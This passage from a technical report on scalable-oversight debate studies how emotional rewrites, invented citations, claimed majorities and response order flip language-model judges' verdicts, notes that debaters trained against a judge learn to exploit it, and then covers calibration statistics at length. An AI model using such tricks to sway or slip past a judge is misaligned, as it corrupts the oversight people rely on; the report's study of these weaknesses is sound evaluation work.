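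Some of these changed verdicts may have been reasonable. Both responses to each mathematics or science question reached the right answer and differed mainly in clarity, and an emotional rewrite could make a response less clear. A judge may also be right to reject a response because it contains an invented citation. Changing a verdict because of a claim about what most people prefer is harder to defend, yet such claims changed about a quarter of the verdicts from the well-calibrated Perplexity Decider.

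A judge's probability can still help a laboratory find weak verdicts, which it could send to a second judge. For most of the changes, 30% of the verdicts with a probability below 0.6 flipped, compared with 3% of those above 0.9. But giving the better response an emotional tone or a citation also reversed confident verdicts, so a debater who used either could avoid the second judge.

An emotional tone, a citation, a claimed majority or a change of order each moved the typical typed model's probability by more than 0.10 on 19% to 24% of prompts without changing its choice. A debater whose reward is the judge's probability gains from any such shift in its favor, while one rewarded only for winning does not.

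### Errors that different models share

A second model is useful as a check only if it makes different mistakes. Lukassen and colleagues found that the typed models and the 2026 language models tended to change their verdicts on the same prompts, with a correlation of 0.95 between the two groups in how easily each prompt reversed a verdict. An emotional rewrite that fooled one model was therefore likely to fool most of the others.

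The overlap in confident errors that *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* found appears in single verdicts as well as in the median of three models. Lukassen and colleagues report that about 96% of the language models' verdicts repeated Jev's wrong answer on Jev's most confident errors, though the doubt about the reference labels applies here too.

Newer models have lost some of these weaknesses. Swapping the order of the responses changed 37 of 100 verdicts beyond chance for GPT-3.5 Turbo and 21 for GPT-4o, but at most 6 for the five language models from 2026. The 2026 models still reacted to emotional tone and citations at least as strongly as the older models did. The typed models still had the order problem, but asking in both orders and averaging the two probabilities removes it by design, though this takes twice as many queries. Emotional tone is harder to correct for, because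 a laboratory would need to know what the response would have looked like without it.

### Debaters that train against the judge

None of these tests used debaters or responses from a model trained to beat the judge in question. Research on debate training is closer to the intended use, and its accuracy results are partly encouraging. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* cites Arnesen and colleagues (2024), who found that training models to win debates against copies of themselves made the judge more accurate. It also cites Wells and colleagues (2026), who used a weaker model as the judge. In that study, training raised accuracy on mathematical problems, but the debaters also learned to exploit the judge.

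*Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* found that an opponent reduces such exploitation but may not end it. According to *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, debate helps only if the debaters are better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones. On code and logic problems where the critic had no such advantage, debate made little difference. We would expect this if debate improves resolution by giving the judge information, since debaters can't pass on information they don't have.

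These findings are about accuracy and exploitation, so they don't show whether the judge's calibration or resolution changed. Judge B, who gives 50 claims a probability of 0.8 and 50 a probability of 0.2, can illustrate why the difference matters (author's own arithmetic). Suppose that, after training, debaters can persuade B to give 0.8 to ten more false claims.

| Judge B | Accuracy | REL | RES | Brier score |
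|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 80% | 0 | 0.090 | 0.16 |
| After training | 70% | 0.012 | 0.042 | 0.22 |

The judge is now miscalibrated, because only 40 of the 60 claims at 0.8 are true. But four-fifths of the increase in the Brier score comes from lost resolution. Recalibrating B would only lower the score from 0.22 to 0.208, because the judge gives the ten newly persuasive false claims the same probability as the 40 true ones.

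## Bias in the components when samples are small

The REL and RES values given for the invented judges are long-run values, which only an unlimited number of claims would produce. A laboratory has to estimate them from the claims it has checked. With a few dozen claims, Murphy's formulas make judges look worse calibrated than they are and usually overestimate their resolution.

### How chance enters the formulas

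A calibrated judge who gives six claims a probability of 50% will usually find that more or fewer than three are true, just as six tosses of a fair coin give exactly three heads less than a third of the time. REL squares the gap between the reported probability and the observed frequency, so chance gaps in opposite directions add up instead of canceling.

To calculate how much they add, suppose group k contains nₖ of the N claims, and a share πₖ of such claims is true in the long run. The observed frequency fₖ varies around πₖ with a variance of πₖ(1 − πₖ)/nₖ, so the expected squared gap is

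E(pₖ − fₖ)² = (pₖ − πₖ)² + πₖ(1 − πₖ)/nₖ

REL weights each group by nₖ/N, which cancels the nₖ in the last term:

expected REL = long-run REL + (1/N) × Σ πₖ(1 − πₖ)

The quantity πₖ(1 − πₖ) is the variance of the outcomes in group k, so with K groups the excess is K times the mean of these variances, divided by N. A group of two claims adds as much to the excess as a group of two hundred with the same πₖ, so every extra report value the judge uses adds another term.

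RES has a similar excess. If the judge's reports carry no information, every πₖ equals the long-run base rate and the true RES is zero, but the observed frequencies still differ from group to group. The K groups would again add K × UNC/N. However, RES measures distances from the observed base rate, which comes from the same claims and so moves with them. This removes one group's worth of variation and leaves

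expected RES of an uninformative judge = (K − 1) × UNC/N

For judges in general, the excess in RES is [Σ πₖ(1 − πₖ) − UNC]/N, and the estimate of UNC is too low by UNC/N (author's own derivation). The excess in RES is negative for an error-free judge, whose groups have no outcome variance, so the formula understates that judge's resolution by UNC/N. Ferro and Fricker (2012), in *A bias-corrected decomposition of the Brier score*, also found that the standard formulas overestimate REL, underestimate UNC, and can err in either direction on RES.

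### Sixty claims in ten bins

Suppose a judge ignores the debates and assigns probabilities at random to 60 claims, using each of the values 0.05, 0.15 and so on up to 0.95 six times. In the long run, half of such claims are true. The table compares the long-run components with the averages that Murphy's formulas would give over many samples of 60 (author's own arithmetic).

| | Long-run value | Average estimate from 60 claims |
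|---|---|---|
| REL | 0.0825 | 0.1242 |
| RES | 0 | 0.0375 |
| UNC | 0.25 | 0.2458 |
| Brier score | 0.3325 | 0.3325 |

This judge knows nothing about the claims but has an apparent RES of 0.0375, over 40% of the 0.09 that judge B got by sorting claims into two halves, one 80% true and the other 20% true.

The Brier score in the last row is correct because it involves no estimated frequencies. It is the average squared difference between each claim's report and its outcome, and this average has the same expected value in a sample as in the long run. REL, RES and UNC all contain squares of frequencies estimated from the sample, and squaring turns random error into systematic error. REL is 0.0417 too high, RES is 0.0375 too high and UNC is 0.0042 too low, so the errors cancel in REL − RES + UNC. A study can therefore report an accurate Brier score with badly distorted components, and checking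 that the components add up won't reveal the problem.

The size of the bias depends on how many different numbers the judge uses. If judge B assessed 60 claims using only 0.8 and 0.2, the average estimate of RES would be 0.091, which is almost exactly right. If B spread the same judgments over five numbers near 0.8 and five near 0.2, the average estimate would be about 0.113, although B would know no more than before (author's own arithmetic).

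The next table gives the average apparent RES of a judge with no information when half the claims are true (author's own arithmetic). The third row uses 154 judgments, the number of human debates in Michael and colleagues' study.

| Claims | 2 bins | 5 bins | 10 bins |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 0.008 | 0.033 | 0.075 |
| 60 | 0.004 | 0.017 | 0.038 |
| 154 | 0.002 | 0.006 | 0.015 |
| 500 | 0.001 | 0.002 | 0.005 |

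This bias matters for the weaker results with human judges. In the experiment with 507 people, the verdicts of the 92 judges who read debates implied a RES of at least 0.006. Chance adds 0.003 on average to a RES calculated from 92 verdicts, so it may account for nearly half of the 0.006 (author's own arithmetic).

### Ferro and Fricker's correction

Since the excess comes from the outcome variance within groups, one can estimate that variance and subtract it. Ferro and Fricker's corrected estimators do this, and Siegert (2013), in *Variance estimation for Brier Score decomposition*, writes them out in full. Let oₖ be the number of true claims among the nₖ in group k, and o the number of true claims among all N. The correction uses two quantities:

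S = (1/N) × Σ oₖ(nₖ − oₖ) / [nₖ(nₖ − 1)]

T = o(N − o) / [N²(N − 1)]

The sum in S covers only groups with at least two claims. The corrected components are

REL′ = REL − S

RES′ = RES − S + T

UNC′ = UNC + T

S and T cancel when the components are combined, so the total is unchanged.

The 27 forecasts of warmer European summers from the earlier example are few enough to work through by hand. Siegert sorted them into five bins, with the following counts. This report's author calculated the last column, which gives each bin's term in S, and the corrected values below.

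| Mean forecast | Summers | Warmer summers | Frequency | Term in S |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.12 | 5 | 1 | 0.20 | 0.200 |
| 0.24 | 4 | 1 | 0.25 | 0.250 |
| 0.54 | 4 | 1 | 0.25 | 0.250 |
| 0.69 | 6 | 5 | 0.83 | 0.167 |
| 0.89 | 8 | 8 | 1.00 | 0 |

The terms add up to 0.867, and dividing by 27 gives S = 0.0321. With 16 warmer summers out of 27, T is 0.0093.

| | Standard | Corrected | Corrected and kept within range |
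|---|---|---|---|
| REL | 0.0225 | −0.0096 | 0 |
| RES | 0.125 | 0.103 | 0.109 |
| UNC | 0.241 | 0.251 | 0.248 |

Two of the corrected values are impossible, because a mean squared distance can't be negative and UNC can't exceed 0.25. REL′ is negative because the forecasts differed from the observed frequencies by less than would be expected from chance alone. These 27 summers therefore give no evidence of miscalibration, although the standard REL of 0.0225 could be mistaken for some.

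The last column uses Siegert's proposed remedy, which shrinks all three corrections by the same factor (0.70 here), just enough to bring every component back into its possible range. This makes a single result easier to present but brings back some of the bias. If researchers replace every negative REL′ with zero and then average over many small studies, the average will be too high, so anyone combining studies should keep the negative values.

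Siegert simulated samples of 250 forecasts from a forecaster who used six probability values. All were calibrated except 100%, for which the true probability was 55%. Over 100 repetitions, the standard estimates of REL and RES were each too high by about 0.003. The corrected estimates were off by about 0.001 and 0.0003, which could be due to chance with 100 repetitions (author's own arithmetic). The correction made individual estimates slightly more variable but reduced the average squared error for REL and RES. It slightly increased the error for UNC.

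With 250 forecasts, however, chance moved a single estimate of REL by about 0.012 in either direction, four times the bias that the correction removed. Corrected estimates are right on average, but the estimate from one study can still be far off. About one in twenty of the random judges in the earlier example would have a corrected RES above 0.03 (author's own arithmetic).

Even large samples can leave REL uncertain when it is small. Siegert also analyzed more than 3,000 daily temperature forecasts for Dresden, spanning ten years. The standard REL was 0.0009 and the corrected one 0.0004, with a margin of about 0.0009 on either side. The margins are calculated as if the days were independent, which Siegert acknowledges may not be true for weather.

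### Why some bias must remain

Ferro and Fricker also proved that no unbiased decomposition exists. A group with one claim shows part of the reason (author's own argument). Any estimate of that group's miscalibration can take only two values, one if the claim is true and one if it is false, so its average over repeated samples is a linear function of the long-run frequency πₖ. The quantity to be estimated, (pₖ − πₖ)², is quadratic in πₖ, so no estimate can be unbiased for every value of πₖ.

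The corrected formulas leave one-claim groups out of S because a single outcome contains no information about variance. If a judge never repeats a number and the researcher doesn't group the reports, S is zero and the correction has almost no effect. RES then remains equal to UNC, as it was for the five subclaims about the software change.

Similarly, Berta, Braun and colleagues (2026) report in *V-ECE* that calibration error in general has no unbiased estimator, even in the simplest possible setting.

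### The recalibrated score is too good

A laboratory that plans to recalibrate a judge can use the decomposition to estimate the recalibrated judge's score, which is UNC − RES. Bröcker (2011), in *Estimating reliability and resolution of probability forecasts through decomposition*, found that the value calculated from a sample is too optimistic, and warned that an assessment based only on the sample's components will be misleading.

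For the random judge, replacing each of the ten numbers with the frequency among its six claims lowers the average score on the same 60 claims from 0.3325 to 0.2083, which is better than the 0.25 for always saying 50%. This improvement is misleading because the frequencies are noise. On new claims, the same replacements score 0.2917 on average, which is worse than 0.25 (author's own arithmetic). The score on the original claims is too low by Σ πₖ(1 − πₖ)/N because the frequencies fit those outcomes too closely, and the score on new claims is too high by the same amount because the replacements are inaccurate.

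The 27 summers probably have the same problem. Their forecasts scored 0.116 after recalibration in five bins, and adding 2S gives an expected score of about 0.18 on new summers. The original forecasts scored 0.139, so this recalibration would probably make them worse (author's own arithmetic).

A smooth curve with two adjustable numbers has less freedom to fit noise than five separate frequencies, but the result also depends on the fitting method. The curve that gave a score of 0.128 was fitted by minimizing the Brier score. When Siegert used maximum likelihood, the usual statistical method, the recalibrated forecasts scored 0.138, hardly better than the originals. Estimates of REL for the same 27 forecasts therefore range from 0.001 to 0.022.

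### Wide and narrow bins

Sorting reports into bins changes what the components measure. Stephenson, Coelho and Jolliffe (2008), in *Two Extra Components in the Brier Score Decomposition*, show that the three terms no longer add up to the Brier score if reports differ within a bin. Two more terms are necessary:

Brier score = REL − RES + UNC + WBV − WBC

WBV, the within-bin variance, is the mean squared difference between each report and the average report in its bin. WBC, the within-bin covariance, is twice the average product of two differences: the report minus its bin's average report, and the outcome minus its bin's frequency of true claims. WBC is positive if the higher reports in a bin tend to go to true claims. A judge who gives 0.72 to some claims in a bin and 0.78 to others increases WBV, and WBC offsets this increase only if the distinction is informative.

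If all the reports are in one bin, RES is zero, WBV is the variance of the reports, and WBC is twice the slope times UNC. The formula is then Yates's decomposition (author's own observation). If each bin contains only one report value, WBV and WBC are both zero and the formula reduces to Murphy's.

Stephenson and colleagues combine the two terms with resolution into a "generalized resolution", RES − WBV + WBC. They tested it on 4,928 forecasts of whether the sea surface along the equatorial Pacific would be warmer than average, using 1, 2, 5 and 10 bins. Ordinary RES rose from zero as the number of bins increased, while generalized resolution changed much less. With few bins, the three-term sum exceeded the true Brier score by up to 25%. But because the Brier score and UNC stay fixed, generalized resolution rises whenever measured REL rises, so it still contains the chance excess from narrow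 bins.

The right bin width depends on the sample size. Suppose a calibrated judge uses the ten values from 0.05 to 0.95 equally often, which gives a true RES of 0.0825 and a true REL of zero. The table shows the results a study would get with unlimited data and the average results it would get with 60 claims (author's own arithmetic).

| Bins | RES, unlimited data | RES, 60 claims | REL, 60 claims |
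|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.003 |
| 2 | 0.063 | 0.065 | 0.006 |
| 5 | 0.080 | 0.090 | 0.014 |
| 10 | 0.083 | 0.106 | 0.028 |

Using two bins discards a quarter of the judge's resolution, and using ten inflates it by more than a quarter. Five bins give the estimate closest to the true resolution, but only because the loss and the inflation partly cancel at this sample size. Wide bins can also hide miscalibration, since overestimates and underestimates in the same bin offset each other. Ferro and Fricker's correction removes most of the inflation from narrow bins, so a researcher who applies it has less reason to choose wide ones, as long as most bins contain several claims.

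The positions of the bins matter as well as their number. In *Stable reliability diagrams for probabilistic classifiers*, Dimitriadis, Gneiting and Jordan (2021) plotted 92 daily rain forecasts for Niamey, the capital of Niger, using 9, 10 and 11 equal bins. The three graphs of frequency against forecast looked drastically different, although the forecasts and outcomes were the same. Putting equal numbers of forecasts in each bin didn't reliably solve the problem. A researcher who can choose the bins after seeing the results can therefore partly choose how well calibrated a judge appears.

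### Letting the data choose the bins

Dimitriadis and colleagues use isotonic regression, which assumes only that claims with higher reports are at least as likely to be true. The procedure groups claims with the same report, sorts the groups by report, and calculates the fraction of true claims in each. When a group has a lower fraction than the group before it, the procedure merges the two and recalculates the fraction. It repeats this until the fraction never falls as the reports rise. The resulting groups serve as bins, so nobody has to choose them.

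The five subclaims about the software change make a short example (author's own arithmetic).

| Report | Outcome | After merging |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.4 | 1 | 0.5 |
| 0.6 | 0 | 0.5 |
| 0.7 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.9 | 1 | 1 |

The outcome falls from 1 to 0 between the reports of 0.4 and 0.6, so recalibration merges those two claims. The recalibrated reports score 0.10, compared with 0.172 for the originals and 0.24 for the base rate. Miscalibration is therefore 0.172 − 0.10 = 0.072, and resolution is 0.24 − 0.10 = 0.14. Murphy's formula would give the maximum resolution of 0.24.

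Dimitriadis and colleagues prove that the components calculated in this way are never negative and always add up exactly. If the frequencies already rise with the reports, the components are the same as Murphy's. In simulations with calibrated forecasts, the method estimated frequencies more accurately than every binning scheme they tried, at every sample size. In their Niamey results, a purely statistical forecast and a corrected version of a leading European weather model had similar miscalibration (0.017 and 0.018), but the statistical forecast had higher resolution (0.056 compared with 0.030).

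Isotonic regression also overstates resolution in small samples, because it is fitted to the same outcomes it is judged on. For the random judge with six claims at each of ten numbers, it gives an average apparent resolution of 0.008, about a fifth of the 0.0375 from ordinary binning. If all 60 reports were different, the figure would be 0.015 (author's own calculation, from a standard result about isotonic regression on random data). Requiring the frequencies to rise removes most of the chance pattern, but some remains because some random sequences happen to rise.

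Dimitriadis and colleagues found that the method does slightly worse than binning with very few bins when the true frequency hardly changes with the reported probability. This is the case for debate judges with almost no resolution, such as those in Liu and colleagues' detective-story experiment.

The method also assigns no resolution to reversed labels such as judge E's. Isotonic regression merges E's two groups into one and gives a resolution of zero instead of 0.09, moving the difference into miscalibration (author's own arithmetic). This may be more useful to a laboratory that would never consider reversing a judge's reports, but it would hide the information in the verdicts of a model with a false belief.

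Dimitriadis and colleagues check whether an apparent departure from calibration is real by simulating outcomes, assuming the reports are correct, and repeating the whole procedure many times. The results show how much a calibrated judge's frequencies would typically differ from the reported probabilities in a sample of that size. This works in small and medium samples, provided the claims are independent.

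### Correcting the expected calibration error

The expected calibration error (ECE), which averages absolute gaps instead of squared ones, is also biased, for a slightly different reason. Sadatsafavi, Rezaeianzadeh and Sadatsafavi (2026), in *Simple, general strategies for correcting the upward bias of calibration summaries*, call the cause folding. An estimated gap can fall on either side of zero, and taking its absolute value makes negative estimates positive. The bias is smaller when the true gap is farther from zero. In their illustration, a true gap of 0.010 appears as 0.025 on average, while a true gap of 0.045 appears as 0.047.

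If the true gap is zero, the apparent gap still averages about 0.8 times the standard error, which Sadatsafavi and colleagues call the noise floor. For six claims that are each 50% likely to be true, the standard error is 0.204 and the noise floor is 0.16. A perfectly calibrated judge with 60 such claims, six in each of ten bins, would therefore have an ECE of about 0.16 on average (author's own arithmetic).

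They propose two corrections. The plug-in method treats the observed gap as the true one, calculates how much folding would add to it, and subtracts that amount. The inversion method finds the true gap that would produce the observed one on average, and gives zero if the observed gap is below the noise floor. Suppose a judge says 0.7 for six claims and three are true. The plug-in method reduces the observed gap of 0.20 to about 0.165, and inversion reduces it to about 0.14 (author's own arithmetic). The plug-in method corrects too little when the true gap is small, because it starts from a gap that chance has already inflated.

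Sadatsafavi and colleagues illustrated the methods with models that predict deaths after a heart attack, using samples of 500 and 32,000 patients. In simulations, global inversion, which shrinks all the gaps by one common factor, removed the most bias, but it could slightly increase the typical error where there was little bias. The methods need only an estimated gap and its standard error at each point, so they would work for debate judges. With six claims in a bin, though, the bell-shaped distribution they assume is a rough approximation.

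Folding can also distort comparisons between groups of different sizes. Michael and colleagues, for example, reported an ECE of 0.11 for 154 debates between people and 0.17 for 96 sessions with a single human advisor. If the judgments had been spread evenly over five bins, a calibrated judge would have shown an ECE of about 0.057 with 154 judgments and 0.072 with 96. The different sample sizes would then explain at most about 0.015 of the 0.06 difference (author's own arithmetic). The rest isn't due to this bias, though it could still be random variation.

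### Testing a recalibration on other claims

Berta and colleagues avoid the optimism that Bröcker described by fitting and testing on different claims. They divide the data into parts, learn a recalibration rule from all but one part, and measure how much the rule improves the score on the part left out. They repeat this for each part and average the improvements. No rule can improve the expected score by more than the true miscalibration, so the estimate is not too high on average, though a poor rule makes it too low.

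The random judge's true REL is 0.0825. Fitting and testing on the same 60 claims gives an average estimate of 0.124, while fitting on 60 claims and testing on new ones gives 0.041. The corresponding estimates of RES, whose true value is zero, are 0.0375 and −0.0375 (author's own arithmetic). A laboratory could report both estimates of each component, since the true value lies between their averages, though not necessarily between the estimates from any particular sample.

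Berta and colleagues extend the approach to absolute gaps, so it can estimate ECE, and to separate measures of overconfidence and underconfidence. Their estimator was among the most accurate of 17 for true-or-false outcomes on test problems built from real classifiers, where the calibration error was known. The estimator learns the rule with gradient boosting, a flexible method that combines many small decision trees. A two-parameter curve would probably be safer with a few dozen judgments, and the guarantee against overestimation holds for any rule learned from separate claims.

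Kernel estimators replace bins with weighted averages over nearby reports. *A Novel Framework for Uncertainty Quantification via Proper Scores for Classification* (2025) tested one on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs for image classifiers. With as few as a couple of hundred images, the estimates came close to the value from all 10,000 test images. A debate study could collect that many judgments, but the result comes from one dataset and one choice of how widely to average, and the estimator may behave differently on a human judge who favors round numbers.

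### What a laboratory can learn without labels

Establishing which claims are true is often the most expensive part of a study. *Calibration without Ground Truth* (Kong, Wang and colleagues, 2026) shows that some miscalibration can be detected without doing so. The method compares a model's reports with those of a weaker model known to be calibrated. If no possible set of outcomes could make both calibrated, the stronger model must be miscalibrated, and the method adjusts its reports as little as needed to remove the contradiction. In tests on three families of language models with about eight billion parameters each, the method reduced ECE by over 40% on common benchmarks.

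Kong and colleagues give the example of a forecaster who says 10% half the time and 70% the other half, for an average of 40%. A second forecaster, known to be calibrated, always says 50%, so the first forecaster's average is 10 points too low. Raising the first forecaster's estimates to 20% and 80% improves the expected Brier score by 0.01, whichever cases turn out true.

A debate experiment that presents two answers in random order can supply such a reference without a second model, because judge A's constant 50% is calibrated for the claim that the first answer is right. A judge whose reports on that claim average 60% in the long run must have a REL of at least 0.1², or 0.01 (author's own arithmetic). This check misses errors that cancel out, such as those of judges C and D, who both average exactly 50%. Only claims with known answers can reveal their miscalibration.

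## Designing a small study of judges

A small team can recruit twenty judges and check the answers to a few hundred subclaims. That is too little data to fill ten bins reliably, and binned estimates are biased in small samples. Other statistics use the individual reports without binning them. Each statistic measures one property and misses certain errors, so a study needs several of them.

*Cognitive Science*, a research agenda from the UK's AI Security Institute, calls for small trials to work out how to run experiments with human judges. It also notes that prover-estimator debate has not yet been tested empirically, and suggests trying it with people.

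### Measuring discrimination

The slope shows how far a judge's reports separate true subclaims from false ones. Its standard error, which measures how far the estimate typically falls from its long-run value, is

standard error = √(s₁²/n₁ + s₀²/n₀)

Here n₁ and n₀ are the numbers of true and false subclaims, and s₁ and s₀ are the standard deviations of the reports within each group. With 30 true and 30 false subclaims and a standard deviation of 0.3 in both groups, the standard error is about 0.08. Judge B's slope of 0.36 is more than four times that, so a study of this size would almost always detect it. The estimate of the slope's size would be less precise, with a 95% interval from about 0.21 to 0.51 (author's own arithmetic).

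Overconfidence tends to raise the slope, so researchers should also report the area under the curve (AUC), the chance that a true subclaim has a higher report than a false one. For a judge with no information and few ties, the AUC averages 0.5, with a standard error of

√[(n₁ + n₀ + 1) / (12 × n₁ × n₀)]

or about 0.075 in this example. Judges B, C and D all have an AUC of 0.80, because they put the subclaims in the same order (author's own arithmetic).

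The AUC can't detect miscalibration. *Calibration* (Van Calster, McLernon and colleagues, 2019) describes two formulas for predicting heart disease that were tested on two million British patients. Their AUCs were 0.771 and 0.776. The formula with the higher AUC overestimated the risk, and at the usual cutoff of 20% it would have selected 206 of every 1,000 men for treatment, compared with 110 for the other.

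The slope and the AUC are averages, so a judge can do well on both and still be wrong about every subclaim of a particular kind.

### Measuring calibration

The simplest check on calibration is the gap between the mean report and the base rate. Its standard error is the standard deviation of the differences between reports and outcomes, divided by the square root of the number of subclaims. For a judge with a Brier score of 0.20 and 60 subclaims, that is about 0.06. If the researchers fix the number of true subclaims at 30 in advance, the base rate no longer varies by chance, and the standard error falls to about 0.04, assuming the reports vary as much as in the earlier example (author's own arithmetic).

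The manual page for *brier*, a command in the statistics program Stata, illustrates how much harder calibration is to measure than discrimination. A local pundit forecast 20 basketball games with an AUC of 0.88, and the slope was 0.26, about three standard errors above zero. The pundit's forecasts averaged 48%, but the team won 65% of the games. The 95% interval for this 17-point gap runs from 36 points too low to 2 points too high, so the gap is not statistically significant (author's own arithmetic for the slope and the interval). Twenty forecasts were enough to show that the pundit could tell likely wins from likely losses, but not enough to show whether the forecasts were too low in general.

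Software often reports the square of the gap, which makes the gap look small. Merkle and Hartman point out that a forecaster who averages 50% on events that happen 40% of the time scores only 0.02 on a scale that runs to 2. The gap itself is easier to interpret, but it is zero for judges C and D.

Logistic calibration catches errors like theirs. It fits the equation

log[f/(1 − f)] = a + b × log[p/(1 − p)]

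where p is the report and f is the frequency of true subclaims at that report. A calibrated judge has an intercept a of 0 and a logistic slope b of 1. As Van Calster and colleagues explain, a logistic slope below 1 means that the estimates are too extreme, and one above 1 means that they are too moderate. A negative intercept suggests that they are too high overall. *T-Cal* (2022) describes a test of both values at once.

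Estimates of the logistic slope are imprecise in small samples. With 60 subclaims, the standard error for judge B is about 0.23 (author's own arithmetic). In *First-Trimester Gestational Diabetes Mellitus Risk Prediction with Machine Learning Techniques*, a test on 160 pregnancies with 23 cases of diabetes gave a logistic slope of 0.56, with an interval from 0.11 to 1.09.

The sign of the intercept is easy to misread. In the same study, the researchers took their intercept of −1.83 to mean that the predictions were too low, but by Van Calster and colleagues' convention it means they were too high. The reported calibration error of 0.341 supports this reading, because predictions averaging less than the 14% of women who had the condition couldn't have produced it (author's own arithmetic). Reporting the plain gap beside the intercept would prevent such mistakes.

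Reports of exactly 0 or 1 are another difficulty, because their log odds are infinite. Researchers have to replace them with values such as 0.01 and 0.99, and the choice of values affects the logistic slope. If judge C's reports were 0.999 and 0.001 instead of 0.99 and 0.01, the slope would fall from 0.30 to 0.20 (author's own arithmetic).

Spiegelhalter's test compares the judge's Brier score with the score we would expect if every report were exactly right:

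Z = Σ(yᵢ − pᵢ)(1 − 2pᵢ) / √[Σ(1 − 2pᵢ)² pᵢ(1 − pᵢ)]

For a calibrated judge, Z falls between −1.96 and 1.96 about 95% of the time. A large positive value usually means overconfidence, and a large negative one underconfidence. Stata reports only the probability of a higher Z, so a researcher who relies on that probability alone would miss judge D's underconfidence.

According to *Spiegelhalter's Z-test*, a documentation page for the calibration package calzone, the test rejected 4.9% of calibrated predictors in simulations with 1,000 forecasts each, close to the intended 5%. But it has limited power when the base rate has shifted. The pundit's forecasts were 17 points too low on average, yet Z was only −0.63, so the test did not detect this error.

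The table shows each statistic for the invented judges (author's own arithmetic). Judge B+ adds 0.1 to each of judge B's reports. Judge H reports 0.9, 0.6, 0.4 and 0.1 equally often, and the subclaims given those reports are true 85%, 87%, 13% and 15% of the time, respectively.

| Judge | REL | Slope | AUC | Mean report − base rate | Logistic slope | Typical Z, 60 subclaims |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
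| A | 0 | 0 | 0.50 | 0 | undefined | undefined |
| B | 0 | 0.36 | 0.80 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| B+ | 0.01 | 0.36 | 0.80 | 0.10 | 0.91 | 0.7 |
| C | 0.036 | 0.59 | 0.80 | 0 | 0.30 | 15 |
| D | 0.04 | 0.12 | 0.80 | 0 | 3.4 | −3.2 |
| E | 0.36 | −0.36 | 0.20 | 0 | −1 | 12 |
| H | 0.038 | 0.35 | 0.86 | 0 | 1 | −0.3 |

H is about as badly calibrated as C, but passes every calibration check in the table because slight overconfidence at 90% offsets strong underconfidence at 60%. H is right almost as often when giving 60% as when giving 90%.

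A full calibration curve would reveal such a pattern, but it needs more data. Van Calster and colleagues cite a suggested minimum of 200 cases with the event and 200 without it, and consider it defensible to report only the intercept and logistic slope in small datasets. In *Honest calibration assessment for binary outcome predictions*, Dimitriadis, Dümbgen and colleagues (2022) construct a band that contains the whole true curve at a chosen confidence level, assuming only that the curve never falls. The band needs at least 5,000 observations to be usefully narrow.

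With a few dozen subclaims, the bell curve only roughly approximates the size of chance errors in these tests. Researchers can instead simulate outcomes from the judge's reports, as in the earlier check on calibration curves. *Classifier Calibration* (2021) describes the same test for any measure of calibration.

### Why passing a calibration test proves little

All these tests assume that the judge is calibrated unless there is strong evidence against it. A small study rarely provides strong evidence, so a team could help miscalibrated judges pass by running a smaller one. Suppose a judge always reports 90% or 10% but is right only 80% of the time. Spiegelhalter's test misses this overconfidence 61% of the time with 30 subclaims, and still misses it about a third of the time with 60 (author's own arithmetic).

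Large studies have the opposite problem of rejecting judges for errors too small to matter. Running many tests also produces false alarms. *Recipes for Calibration Checks in Safety-Critical Applications* (Valentin, 2026) calculates that ten independent tests, each with a 5% chance of rejecting a calibrated forecaster, will produce at least one rejection about 40% of the time. Researchers should therefore choose their main test in advance.

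An equivalence test reverses the burden of proof. The researchers choose a margin, the largest error they would accept in either direction, and conclude that the judge is calibrated enough only if the data rule out anything larger. *Beyond “Non-Significant” Results* (Tomek, Caldwell and Eisner, 2026) explains the usual method, a pair of one-sided tests. One tests whether the true error could be above the upper limit, and the other whether it could be below the lower limit. Rejecting both possibilities at the 5% level is the same as finding that the 90% confidence interval lies entirely inside the margin.

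The pundit's 90% interval runs from 33 to 2 points too low, so it doesn't fit within a margin of ten points in either direction (author's own arithmetic). The forecasts pass the ordinary test for a gap but fail the equivalence test, so 20 games are too few to settle the question.

The next table shows roughly how many independent judgments a study needs for an 80% chance of confirming that a judge with no average bias is within the margin. The figures are the author's own arithmetic and use the same standard deviations as the earlier examples.

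| Margin for the gap | True subclaims vary by chance | Number of true subclaims fixed |
|---|---|---|
| 5 points | 690 | 310 |
| 10 points | 170 | 77 |
| 15 points | 77 | 34 |

Confirming that the average is right still wouldn't rule out judges like C and D. Showing that judge B's logistic slope lies between 0.8 and 1.2 would take about 700 judgments (author's own arithmetic).

Dharmarathne, Hanea and Robinson (2022), in *Are Experts Well-Calibrated?*, found a similar problem in tests of experts who give ranges they are 80% or 90% sure contain the right value. Researchers often check whether the share of ranges that do contain it exactly matches the stated confidence. Even a perfectly calibrated expert is less likely to pass this check as the number of questions grows. With 90% ranges, such an expert is right on exactly 9 of 10 questions 39% of the time, but on exactly 90 of 100 only 13%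 of the time (author's own arithmetic).

Dharmarathne and colleagues' equivalence test, with a margin of five points, avoids this but has little power with the 10 to 30 questions that experts usually answer. In a Japanese study of nuclear waste disposal, one expert's 90% ranges contained the right value 14 times out of 16, about as close to 90% as 16 questions allow. The result fell on the test's boundary, where a random draw decides the outcome, and the expert failed the test.

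The margin should depend on how the protocol uses the reports. When the protocol multiplied them, a five-point error on each of ten subclaims was enough to make a probably false argument look probably true, so a five-point margin would be too wide for that protocol. A wider margin is acceptable if the protocol only checks whether a report is above one half, as long as few reports are near that cutoff. Tomek and colleagues recommend stating the margin prominently and justifying it. Lakens (2017), in *Equivalence Tests*, recommends setting it before seeing the data.

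Valentin also proposes tests that reject only overconfidence, since a robot near a cliff is safer if it overestimates its own uncertainty. Such a test needs about 28% fewer judgments than one that also checks for underconfidence, for the same margin and power (author's own arithmetic). It suits a protocol in which underconfident reports do no harm, but not one that uses the report as a reward, where judge D's underconfidence meant that honesty earned less reward than lying.

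### How much information repeated judgments carry

Asking each judge about many subclaims produces more data, but the judgments aren't independent. A trusting judge will tend to report probabilities that are too high on all of them. The earlier formula for correlated votes applies here too, with m judgments per judge and a correlation of ρ between two judgments by the same judge. *Cluster-randomized Studies in Educational Research* calls the formula's denominator, 1 + ρ(m − 1), the design effect.

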